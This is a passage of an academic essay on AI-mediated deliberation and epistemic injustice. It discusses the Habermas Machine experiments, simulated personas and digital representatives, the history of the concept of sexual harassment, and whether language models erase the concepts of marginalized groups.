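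5. **A real vote.** The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. **Critiques.** Each participant privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
7. **Revision.** The machine writes new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank them and then choose between the old winner and the new one.

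If five residents used it to discuss the night shelter, the man who sleeps there could object that the first statement calls rough sleepers a nuisance. The landlord would never see the objection, only whatever difference it made to the next statement.

### What the experiments found

The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for those statements being longer.

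That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional facilitator might have done better. The comparison also left out the critique phase, so it did not test whether the machine responds to objections better than a person does. It also does not show that the machine is fairer. A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly.

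The main evidence on fairness comes from a different measurement. The researchers used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the minority's weight *w* in the equation

$$\text{statement} = w \times \text{minority opinion} + (1-w) \times \text{majority opinion}.$$

On average the minority made up 29 per cent of a group, and its weight in the first statements was the same, at 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. If the minority stands at −1 and the majority at +1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28, which is somewhat closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

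In another experiment, 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some from a machine that had received the critiques and some from a machine that had not. The groups preferred the statements that took the critiques into account. Supporters have this kind of check in mind, since a human mediator who has read a critique cannot go back to not knowing it for comparison.

However, a position on a line is a limited measure of whether anyone heard the minority. The travelling woman might write that she is not homeless, and a revised statement could move closer to her opinion of the shelter while still counting her among the homeless. Her measured weight would then rise even though the statement left out her objection.

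The machine also gives each participant's predicted vote equal weight, which is not the same as giving each speaker the credibility they deserve. The man from the shelter knows what happens there at night, while another resident may only be guessing. Under Fricker's rule, hearers should trust him more on that subject. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Even if the machine has no status to defend, it predicts the votes of people who do. If the other residents disbelieve the man out of prejudice, an accurate reward model will predict that they would reject a statement based on his word, and that statement will probably lose.

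Participants' own views also changed. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, and this gap widened by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that people moved towards the majority merely because they had seen more statements on its side, and concluded that the content of the statements changed their views. Because participants wrote and voted privately, social pressure is a less likely explanation than it would be if they had met in person. But a statement presented as the group's view could still lead some people to conform.

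The researchers got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions and heard from no experts.

### Agreement without exchange

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this process is barely deliberation. Participants work alone and act four times on each question, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements. They cannot defend their own arguments or challenge anyone else's. He calls them "political patients" rather than "political agents". He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who wanted participants to be open to agreement but did not think a discussion had failed if it ended in disagreement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly calls for AI that supports the human and relational side of democratic participation.

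Palomo Hernández is right about exchange between participants. Habermas's rules let anyone question any assertion, but someone using the Habermas Machine can question only the group's statement. The shelter user cannot ask the landlord what he means by "nuisance", and the landlord cannot ask the shelter user why some people would rather sleep outside.

His complaint about agreement is less convincing. Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. Still, the machine selects statements for predicted endorsement, so it will report a disagreement only when doing so makes a statement more likely to be selected.

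In one of the experiments, 372 people rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change. The summary of the research describes this as people directly exchanging views, but they could not reply to what they read. The experiment shows that the machine's statements bring people together more than reading separate opinions does. It does not answer Palomo Hernández, because it does not compare the machine with a conversation.

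The deliberative theorist Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg wrote a letter to *Science* about how participants judged the machine. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they are concerned that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective, when they have misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements and how its makers tuned the models.

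These choices can decide whose view prevails. Suppose four residents would give statement A nine out of ten and the man from the shelter would give it zero, while all five would give statement B six. A has the higher average, 7.2 against 6, and wins a ranked vote because four of the five prefer it. B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. All these rules treat the residents equally in some sense, and somebody has to choose between them. A resident who believes that a computer has found the group's common view may accept A without realizing that somebody chose the rule that selected it.

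Researchers could test Cohen and Kugelberg's suggestion by telling half the participants that a person wrote a statement and the other half that a machine did. They could also explain the voting rule to some participants before asking whether the result was fair. If the machine's advantage disappeared, its perceived objectivity would account for much of it.

### Voices for people who are absent

Larger proposals now build on the Habermas Machine, whose 2024 experiments used groups of up to five. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI could ease the conflict between broad participation, political equality and meaningful deliberation. One of its ideas is to divide 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables, find common ground at each table, and combine the results in stages. Other researchers use models to represent people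 who do not take part.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) presents a tool that Fulay and Roy built to transcribe a discussion and create three personas representing absent people whom the decision would affect. Each persona has a biography and written comments on what the group has overlooked. Fulay and Roy had the idea after watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to play such roles.

Nineteen students tried the tool at a three-day assembly on making a university campus more sustainable, a subject they all already cared about. They worked in groups of four or five, first drafting questions for an expert panel and then reading the personas' comments. The students strongly agreed that the tool had started discussion about missing perspectives. Several personas owned small local businesses, and two groups closely followed the tool's suggestions when writing questions about the cost of green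 policies to such businesses. But the students used only a minority of the tool's questions, and some complained that the questions were too general. The tool's instruction that the model keep its questions "relatively general" probably contributed to this.

One persona was a university facilities worker. A student remarked that such workers know more about where waste occurs than the president or senior researchers do. The remark reverses a common credibility deficit, at least in principle. The students had learned that they ought to ask a facilities worker, but the persona had no information about where that university was wasting energy, so they still needed to find a real worker.

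Fulay and Roy did not ask real facilities workers or business owners whether the personas represented them well. They also did not compare the tool with ordinary role-play, so nobody knows how much the model added. One student warned that the tool could be a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". A council that can simulate a rough sleeper in seconds may make less effort to invite one. Participants can also sympathize with a persona that will never tell them they have misunderstood. Fulay and Roy conclude that organizers should present the tool as a way to start discussion, not as a person or community.

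*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) describes discussions in which models can play every part. A user asks a model to invent ten people with different stakes in an issue, then asks which perspectives are missing and has it revise the list. The model then writes their discussions of values and policies and ranks the options for each person. Rountree and Gastil suggest using these simulations to train facilitators and to advise officials who have to act quickly, for example at the start of a pandemic. They want the simulations to support human judgement, not replace it.

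Training facilitators is the safer use of simulated discussions, because a facilitator who practises on an unrealistic argument can correct what they learned when they meet a real one. In an emergency, an official might show the simulated discussion to the communities concerned and ask for comments. This gives people something definite to respond to, but it also frames the problem before they say anything. Pottle's worry about discussions that start from how better-placed people understand a problem applies here too.

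*A replica for our democracies?* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes using *digital twins*, computer models that imitate a real system, to find out which ways of selecting participants, running discussions and making decisions work best. Experiments with real assemblies are expensive, and some would be unethical. The town could try a hundred simulated assemblies before paying for a real one. But the simulation would have to reproduce whatever silences people. A simulated tenant cannot lose her home, so unless the designers model her fear of the landlord, the results will not show which kind of meeting would get a real tenant to speak.

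### Digital representatives

A persona stands for a type of person, but in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to represent particular individuals. Using data from groups of three to five people, they trained the models to write what each person would have written during a process much like the Habermas Machine's. They report that training such representatives is feasible.

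They also ask how to tell a good representative from a bad one. The obvious test is whether it responds exactly as the person would. They consider this too strict in one way, because some differences of wording do not matter, and too weak in another, because small errors can build up over several exchanges. They compare results instead. In slightly simplified notation, their measure of how far representatives fall short is

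$$\max_{\tau,Q}\; L\big(\,\mathbb{E}[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^*,\tau],\;\; \mathbb{E}[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde{\pi},\tau]\,\big).$$

Here π* is how the real participants behave, π̃ is how the group behaves with representatives in it, and τ is the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome ω. Q is a way of scoring outcomes for the participants, 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen, and *L* measures the difference between the two averages. The formula uses the procedure and scoring that make this difference largest. If even the largest difference is zero, the representatives are as good as the people.

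A representative can therefore leave out anything that makes no difference to the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues compare this to ignoring style and keeping content. But the procedure determines what makes a difference. If it classes the travelling woman as homeless whatever she writes, a representative that drops her objection to that label will produce the same outcome as she would, so it counts as perfect. Including procedures whose outcomes depend on her objection would expose the omission, but the researchers would first have to realize that her objection mattered.

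Researchers disagree about how far to take representation of this kind. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses an earlier project by Gudiño and colleagues, who built simple digital twins of citizens from their demographics and choices between pairs of policies. Gudiño and colleagues said these twins were far from fit for political representation. *Habermolt* (2026) takes up the idea under the subtitle "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives".

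*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) moves away from individual delegates because of worries about privacy, manipulation and citizens losing their political skills. It instead proposes twins of political parties, built from records of the parties' decisions and statements, which people could use to hold the parties to account. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) likewise contrast agents that deliberate for people with tools that prompt people to examine their own values. A speech in the SayIt archive compares delegated deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us.

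### Being predicted without being answered

By Jarrett and colleagues' measure, the man from the shelter would lose nothing if a digital representative predicted him perfectly and the vote came out as it would have with him there.

But if he had been in the hall, he could have asked the residents why they were closing the shelter. Somebody would have had to give him a reason, and he could have shown that it was mistaken or reminded them of it a year later. A model could write him a reply, but no resident would have to stand by it. The residents would also never have had to treat him as someone who knows things they don't, so the result could resemble Dotson's testimonial quieting even if nobody had slighted him.

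He might also have learned from the others and changed his mind, and a prediction of what he thinks today leaves that out. The designers could have the machine predict what he would conclude after a discussion, but he could not check that prediction against his own experience because he never had the discussion.

He also needs a way to correct his representative. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* warns that mediation by models alone can undermine legitimacy when participants cannot contest how they are represented. The Habermas Machine is better than a digital representative in this respect because its users write their own opinions and critiques and vote on the results.

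People do not always need a reply, though. Voters in a secret ballot don't get one, and someone who expects the residents to laugh at him may prefer a procedure that counts his views without requiring him to attend the meeting. Tom Robinson would surely have accepted an acquittal from a jury that never spoke to him. For a person who now gets neither influence nor a reply, accurate prediction could be a real improvement.

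Using a model to predict the man's views is harder to defend when he could have come if the council had met at another hour. He then loses his chance to reply because the council found it easier to predict his views than to invite him. Enríquez and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping models in a supporting role, since they think mutual justification requires people to take part. The council could follow their advice by letting a model sort three thousand comments while requiring a named councillor to answer the main objections.

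## Whether reflection can produce a concept that no participant has

A councillor who promises to answer the main objections to closing the shelter can answer only those that people have managed to put into words. Defenders of idealized deliberation expect better conditions to bring out the rest, while Pottle and Dotson doubt this. The disagreement is hard to settle while "better conditions" can mean giving participants more facts, better inference, a hearing for everyone, or new concepts. Each would have changed something different for Carmita Wood, who lost her claim for unemployment insurance after a professor's advances drove her from her job.

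### Four improvements

Suppose the officials who handled Wood's claim had a complete record of what happened. They would know that fending off the professor had made her physically ill, which might have been enough for her claim to succeed. But they would still have to decide which facts belong together. If their forms sort resignations into pay, health, family and "personal reasons", the women who left because of men's advances are spread across those categories and never counted together.

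In practice, people started counting cases of sexual harassment after they had the term. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) describes a survey that campaigners sent to over 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups in August 1976, more than a year after Wood's supporters coined the term. Every group that replied had taken calls about sexual coercion at work, but few had any information on it and none had a programme to help.

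If the officials would pay someone who left a job because the fumes made her ill, consistency gives them a reason to pay Wood. A flawless reasoner might therefore reach the right answer by analogy, without any new concept. But officials who think of the professor's behaviour as flirting are unlikely to notice the analogy with a workplace hazard.

Wood was not the only woman to ask for a hearing. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts issued opinions on claims that sexual coercion at work was sex discrimination, and all but one rejected them. Judges called the problem personal, isolated, and unrelated to sex or employment. Some of them may have understood the women but disagreed with them about the law. Still, a court that hears women one at a time can easily take each for an isolated case. The women also could not recognize a pattern until they had heard one another. In *Woman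 Alone* (1975), Wood described becoming a public figure over an issue that had "only been whispered about".

Once the officials have the concept of sexual harassment, they can ask whether the professor harassed Wood, instead of whether she had a good enough personal reason to leave. One of the six cases suggests how much this matters. Paulette Barnes lost in 1974, but in July 1977 an appeals court ruled that what she described was illegal discrimination. In between, the way lawyers and the public classified her experience had changed. Press coverage and political pressure probably also contributed to the reversal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the concept.

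### A rule that nobody can state

An example with invented numbers shows how the fourth improvement differs from the other three. In a workplace, 80 per cent of advances are welcome, each worth +1 to the people involved. The other 20 per cent are unwelcome pressure, each worth −10. The staff are meeting to choose a rule, but their only word for both kinds of advance is "flirting".

| Rule | From welcome advances | From pressure | Average per advance |
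|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all flirting | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 | −1.2 |
| Forbid all flirting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbid only the pressure | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The staff can state only the first two rules, so their best option is to forbid everything. The third rule would be better for them, but nobody can propose it.

More evidence about flirting would not help them to state it. If *p* is the share of advances that are pressure, allowing everything is worth

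$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p,$$

which is above zero only when *p* is less than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The staff can't measure *p* directly, since they have no word for what it counts, but they could find out whether flirting does more harm than good on average. A perfect answer would tell them which of their two rules is better. If *p* were 5 per cent, for example, they would rightly allow all flirting and gain 0.45 per advance. The rule against pressure would give them 0.95, and the people under pressure would bear the whole of the difference.

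Ordinary language is richer than this, so the staff might well get around the problem by combining words they already have, for example by forbidding "flirting that the other person does not want and cannot safely refuse". But anyone who can say that already distinguishes pressure from flirting, and so has the concept without the name. Something similar seems to have happened in Ithaca, where a local newspaper ran the headline "Women Fight 'Intimidation'" on 5 April 1975, about a month before the speak-out. People were already discussing the subject publicly using an older word, so the gap in real cases may be a matter of degree.

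The staff could also use a rough substitute, such as a ban on advances by bosses. Suppose bosses make 30 of every 100 advances, half of them welcome, and co-workers make the other 70, of which 65 are welcome. The ban leaves 65 welcome advances and 5 cases of pressure, for an average of 0.15. This is better than forbidding all flirting, but it doesn't help people whom co-workers pressure.

### Learning and discovering

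Economists formally distinguish learning which possibility is true from discovering a new one. In the standard theory, Bayesian updating, a person lists the possibilities, gives each a probability, and crosses off those that new evidence rules out. The person then scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion so that they add up to one. Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that on this theory the list can only shrink. Columbus could have listed drowning, turning back and reaching India among the possible results of his voyage, but not finding a new continent.

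Karni and Vierø build the list of possibilities from *acts*, the things a person could do, and *consequences*. Each possibility, called a *state*, specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence gives 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because each of the four old states splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have. The rule against pressure is a new act in this sense.

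Their main result concerns what happens to beliefs after a discovery. If *s* and *s′* are two states that the person already considered possible, and π and π* are the probabilities before and after discovering a new consequence, then

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')} = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}.$$

The new states take probability from each old state in proportion to that state's probability. When a new act splits an old state, the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the original.

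These two kinds of discovery would lead an insurance official to different conclusions. Suppose he thinks that 60 per cent of women who resign do so for better pay and 40 per cent for personal reasons. He then learns about sexual harassment and decides that it accounts for 20 per cent of resignations. If he treats it as a reason outside his old list, the other figures fall to 48 and 32 per cent. If he decides that "personal reasons" included it all along, pay stays at 60 per cent and the 40 splits into 20 and 20. Both updates keep the three-to-two ratio between his original two categories. The second is surely closer to the truth about women like Wood, but the official has to work that out for himself, and he also needs a source for the 20 per cent.

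In other models, a discovery can change more of what the official believed. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), becoming aware of something can make a person more uncertain, because they may not know how to interpret the new idea, or less uncertain, because they have learned something about their own unawareness. In Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can rule out states that the person had thought possible. The official might reasonably stop trusting his other categories once he sees how much one of them obscured.

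The models describe how a rational person should revise beliefs once someone has discovered a new concept, but they do not explain how to discover one. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects full information to close a hermeneutical gap. If "full information" means the truth about every possibility already on the list, the staff can have it and still be unable to forbid pressure. If it means every truth in every vocabulary, it includes the missing concept by definition, and a philosopher who lacks that concept can't work out what the informed staff would decide.

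Participants can at least suspect that something is missing. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who act on that expectation. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a way to represent this, in which a person reserves one event for whatever is not yet understood and assigns part of it to each new discovery. The staff might notice that some people describe flirting as the best part of the job while others are leaving because of it. That would be a good reason to make their ban temporary and keep asking questions, even though nobody can yet say what a better rule would be.

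### Comparing lives from the outside

The constructed example assumed that pressure is worth −10 and a welcome advance +1. An ideal participant is supposed to be able to make this comparison well. Philosophers have examined a similar figure in *full-information accounts* of a person's good. In Peter Railton's version, as Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it.

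These accounts explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The accounts also connect a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of this by asking why anyone should care about her own good if it need not be related to what moves her.

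Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the informed self has to know what each is like for the person living it, and some lives are hard to know from outside. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument published on LessWrong, describes two ways the informed self might find out. It could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But a sheltered life feels different to somebody who remembers a hundred worldly ones, so the informed self would not experience it as its owner does. Alternatively, it could forget each life before starting the next, but then it might give conflicting judgements at different times and would need some further way to decide between them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping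 our capacity to value".

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati makes two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. The first is that a person may not care what her informed self wants for her. For example, someone who hurts her friends by pointing out their failings cannot fully understand the hurt without more empathy than she has. An informed self with that empathy would want her to stop, but she may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it.

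Rosati's second objection is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing what sort of person to become, and fully appreciating each life requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who appreciated both would have to change so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

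The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and may also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known everyday example. A person cannot know what parenthood will be like for her until she has a child, and by then she judges it by values that parenthood may have given her.

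Together, these objections raise a problem for an ideal participant who is supposed to understand both Wood and the professor. The professor may have experienced his advances as a minor pleasure and hardly remembered them. A participant who could feel that pleasure as he did, and the months of dread as Wood did, might have no neutral position from which to weigh one against the other.

But these objections are less damaging in a case this stark. The officials need to know that the professor's behaviour made Wood ill and led to her losing a job, and that he could have given it up with little sacrifice. They don't have to rank her whole life against his. *Against utilitarianism* reports several replies along these lines. Stephen Campbell thinks a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa argues that one can judge a life well without adopting the viewpoint of the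 person living it. Norlin adds that Rosati has shown that such an adviser is difficult to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

Norlin also suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest account, on which an informed person knows everything she is *capable* of knowing. Such an adviser is more plausible but could still lack the relevant concept, because what a person is capable of knowing depends partly on the concepts she has. An official in 1974 might have known everything he could and still have had no idea what had happened to Wood.

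### Inventing a concept together

A defender of the ideal can reply that people invent concepts, often by talking. If ordinary women in Ithaca could name sexual harassment in a few months, then people with unlimited time, equal standing and nothing to fear should be able to do at least as well. This is a much better reply than adding more information.

Baker's history of the Ithaca group strengthens this reply. In the autumn of 1974, Lin Farley was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell. Her students had little analytical writing to read on the subject, so she used consciousness-raising, a feminist practice in which women compared their experiences. Farley realized that every woman in the room had left or lost at least one job because of men's behaviour. Then Wood came to Farley's programme for help. According to Karen Sauvigné, one of Farley's colleagues, the staff, the students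 and Wood had all had such an experience, and none of them had ever told anyone. They soon formed an organization and held a speak-out, which about 275 women attended and where about 20 testified.

None of these women had the missing concept at the start, and nobody supplied it to them. They pooled experiences that each had taken for her own bad luck, saw what the experiences had in common, and chose a name for it. Habermas's rules would protect every step of this reasoning.

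The same history shows that Farley's students also needed to talk mainly with other women, where nobody had to defend what she said to the man she was talking about. An ideal discussion, however, includes everyone concerned. If the professor had been in the room, exercising his equal right to question any assertion, he might have explained away each story before anyone could compare it with the next, even if his questions were sincere. The rules of discourse protect his right to ask them and do not specify whether the women should first have met without him.

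### Who meets whom, and in what order

If idealized deliberation includes inventing concepts, its result may depend on arrangements of this kind. The history of the concept of sexual harassment provides some evidence, because several groups worked on the problem at about the same time from different starting points.

Three of the women in the first six court cases were African American, and two worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. They already knew how the law treated racial harassment, which helped them see sexual coercion at work as discrimination. The founders of the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had worked at a rape crisis centre, and they often described such coercion as violence against women. Women in mining and construction faced hostility from male co-workers who wanted them out, so they pressed for a definition that went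 beyond a boss's demands for sex. Each group extended the concepts it already had and noticed something the others might have missed.

The differences were larger between countries. In *Employment Discrimination or Sexual Violence*, Saguy compared American and French law on sexual harassment as of 2000. Americans coined the term "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s, and it reached France through Quebec in the 1980s. American feminists worked through the courts, where they could build on existing law against racial discrimination. French feminists had much less discrimination law to build on, but their country had a strong tradition of criticizing abuses of authority, and they got their opportunity when parliament reformed the penal code in 1991.

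| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| What the wrong is | Sex discrimination in employment | Sexual violence through abuse of authority |
| Who can commit it | Bosses and co-workers | People with official authority over the victim |
| Where it applies | The workplace | Any relationship of official authority |
| Main remedy | Money from the employer | Prison or a fine for the harasser |

A woman whose co-workers surrounded her with pornography and sexual taunts could win her case in the United States, but French law did not count the same treatment as sexual harassment. *The European Transformation of Harassment Law* similarly describes American harassment law as growing into "almost unrecognizable forms" in continental Europe.

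None of this was ideal deliberation. Saguy attributes the French definition partly to anti-American rhetoric in parliament, which idealized participants would presumably have ignored. They would also have kept talking, which sometimes corrects a bad start. The Cambridge group first hoped that rape crisis centres would take on sexual harassment, but later concluded that rape and harassment were very different issues. American federal guidelines eventually covered both a boss's demands and a hostile workplace. In 2002 French lawmakers dropped the requirement that the harasser have authority over the victim. But as *Europeanization or National Specificity* explains, they left harassment among the crimes of sexual violence. The two countries came closer to agreeing on which behaviour to forbid, but still disagreed about what was wrong with it.

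The workplace example shows how an early choice can last. If the staff first think of banning advances by bosses, the average rises from 0 to 0.15, and they no longer have to give up welcome advances from co-workers. The people bosses were pressuring now have what they need and may stop coming to meetings. The five in every hundred who remain have fewer allies and a harder case to make, since most of the advances still allowed are welcome. Perfectly patient reasoners would keep looking for the rule that yields 0.8, but they could not tell when they had found the last useful concept and could stop.

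Someone may also have an interest in which concept comes first. An employer might propose the ban on advances by bosses because it leaves him with no duty to deal with advances by co-workers. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses a similar possibility in economic theory, where one party may expand another's awareness for strategic reasons. Habermas excludes such strategic proposals by requiring speakers to be sincere, but they are harder to exclude in real meetings.

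The order in which people meet can affect which concepts they form, and how much this matters depends on what an ideal discussion is for. David Enoch, a philosopher quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, observes that people check a watch's batteries because the time is independent of the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Someone who treats ideal discussion as a way of discovering an independent wrong can say that American and French campaigners each discovered part of it. There was certainly something to discover, since *Enter at Your Own Risk*, the opening of a history of the movement, traces the experience back to indentured servants in the seventeenth century. Someone who holds that a norm is valid *because* people would agree to it under ideal conditions has a harder problem. If two equally ideal discussions would end with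 different concepts and rules, they must accept both results or give a reason for preferring one order of meetings.

Anyone who wants a machine to compute the answer faces the same choice. Coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, includes people's influence on one another as they grow up together, so its designers would have to decide who influences whom. They could run the process in many orders and keep only the results common to every run. Applied to the laws that Saguy compared, this method would keep the rule against a boss demanding sex but drop the one against tormenting a co-worker. It would therefore fail the people whose experience only some of the groups had noticed.

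It would be more useful to give real people the different concepts and let them decide which to adopt. (Whether a language model could supply concepts rare in its training text is a separate question.) People would have to understand a concept before they could reasonably accept advice that depends on it. Shemmer argues that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. An official in 1974 who received the verdict "pay her, because he sexually harassed her" would have needed someone to explain "sexually harassed", and the best people to explain it would have been women like those in Farley's class.

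## Whether language models carry or erase marginalized groups' concepts

Today, a woman making a claim like Carmita Wood's, or the official handling it, could type the facts into a language model. The model would very probably mention sexual harassment, because the term is now common in training text. It is much less clear what a model would do with a concept that only a small or poor community uses.

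One hypothesis is that language models could spread marginalized groups' concepts. A model learns from far more text than anybody could read, including forums and memoirs in which members of these groups explain their lives, so it may have learned concepts that most hearers lack. Someone who describes a confusing experience to the model could then get a name for it within seconds.

The opposing hypothesis is that models favour dominant interpretations, because they learn most from what people write most often and their later training rewards conventional answers. A marginalized person would then get the majority's account of her own life. Both hypotheses could be partly true, since a model might have learned a concept but rarely use it.

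### Three failures

Suppose the travelling woman's community has a word for moving people on so often that no council has to count them as residents. If she asked a model to help with her letter about the shelter, it could fail her in three ways:

- The word is absent from the training data, perhaps because travellers use it only in speech. (If nobody has coined the word yet, the model would have to invent it.)
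- The word is in the data and the model can define it, but seldom produces it. She describes being moved on, and the model replies with advice about homelessness.
- The model produces the word with its meaning altered, for example as a colourful synonym for sleeping rough.

Collecting more text could supply an absent word, but it may not help when the model has learned a word but doesn't use it. An altered meaning may be the hardest failure to notice, because the council would see the woman's own word on the page and think it had understood her.

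### Why a rare concept might get lost

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, blames what he calls *epistemic conformism*, a tendency to treat information as relevant only when, and because, it is statistically dominant. He imagines Irina, a girl at puberty who searches Google to understand her new feelings for other girls. Most of what she finds reflects heterosexual perspectives, and much of it is overly sexualized. She comes away with a picture of her sexuality that doesn't feel like her own.

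Miragoli distinguishes two faults in such a system. It is *deficient* because it handles rare material badly. This fault does not by itself single out marginalized groups, since it affects all rare opinions, including those of neo-Nazis. The system's data are also *toxic* because dominant groups write most of what is online, and their writing contains their prejudices. Together, these faults make minority groups' concepts especially likely to disappear. Miragoli says that Irina suffers *zetetic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as an inquirer, whether or not her search would have taught her anything.

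This argument is conceptual, and Miragoli makes it mainly about search engines and recommendation systems. It applies less well to a chatbot, which predicts what is likely to follow the text it has received. If a community's word appears in one in 10,000 conversations about housing but in three in ten of the community's own, a prompt that clearly comes from a member could often bring the word up. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, extends the charge of conformism to chatbots, arguing that they express an average of human attitudes and treat minority interpretations as "noise". He offers no measurements, and "average" poorly describes a system whose output depends so much on the prompt.

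But the people who most need a concept are often the least able to write the prompt that would produce it. Irina, for example, doesn't know the words that would lead her to better answers. She could still describe what she feels, but only a test could show whether that would be enough to produce the concept.

### Ignorance, access and erasure

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe two other problems. One is *generative hermeneutical ignorance*, in which a system misrepresents a group or leaves it out because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret the group's experience. Their example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Aztec warriors smile beside Spanish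 conquistadors. The system had clearly learned something about how these people dressed, so the pictures seem to alter meaning rather than omit it. However, the evidence is a single slideshow, and asking for selfies may itself have produced the smiles.

In *hermeneutical access injustice*, a system gives people unequal access to information depending on who they are. Kay and colleagues cite an experiment by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about deaths in particular airstrikes. On average it gave lower figures in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for a strike on alleged Kurdish fighters. For Israeli strikes it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew. The experiment measured access to facts rather than concepts. Someone who receives too low a figure still understands what an airstrike is, so the case fits Fricker's distributive kind of epistemic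 injustice better than her hermeneutical kind. Access to a concept could also be unequal if a model explained it well in English but badly in the language of the people who use it.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) focuses more on how models affect a group's own thinking. It describes *generative hermeneutical erasure*, in which people who rely on a model gradually lose concepts that the model statistically marginalizes. For the Akan people of Ghana, for example, *okra* is what gives life to the body. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT "What gives life to the body?" and three similar questions, each answerable with an Akan concept, but none of the replies used those concepts. Mollema accepts that a model can define them, so the model contains these concepts but seldom produces them.

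Four questions that give no hint of who is asking are weak evidence of erasure. Most people who ask what gives life to the body probably want a biological answer, and Mollema agrees that a model need not answer in Akan terms by default. It would be more worrying if a Ghanaian pupil got the same answer after mentioning her grandmother's beliefs.

Research by Atari and colleagues, who tested how ChatGPT groups words, gives Mollema better evidence of a dominant default. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", one can pair the two foods or pair the bread with the oven that bakes it. ChatGPT strongly favoured grouping by category, as people in rich Western countries do, whereas people elsewhere tended to group things by how they are used. But the test measures only the model's output. To show erasure, researchers would have to find that Akan speakers who rely on models come to use their own concepts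 less, and for now that is only a prediction.

Mollema also reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek declined to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. He counts this as erasure too, but the refusal probably has little to do with how often people write about Ai. A concept can go unused because it is rare or because somebody has blocked it, and collecting more text would not remove a block. Kay and colleagues add that developers who have seen evidence of such faults and don't fix them show the willful ignorance Pohlhaus described.

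### Languages with little text online

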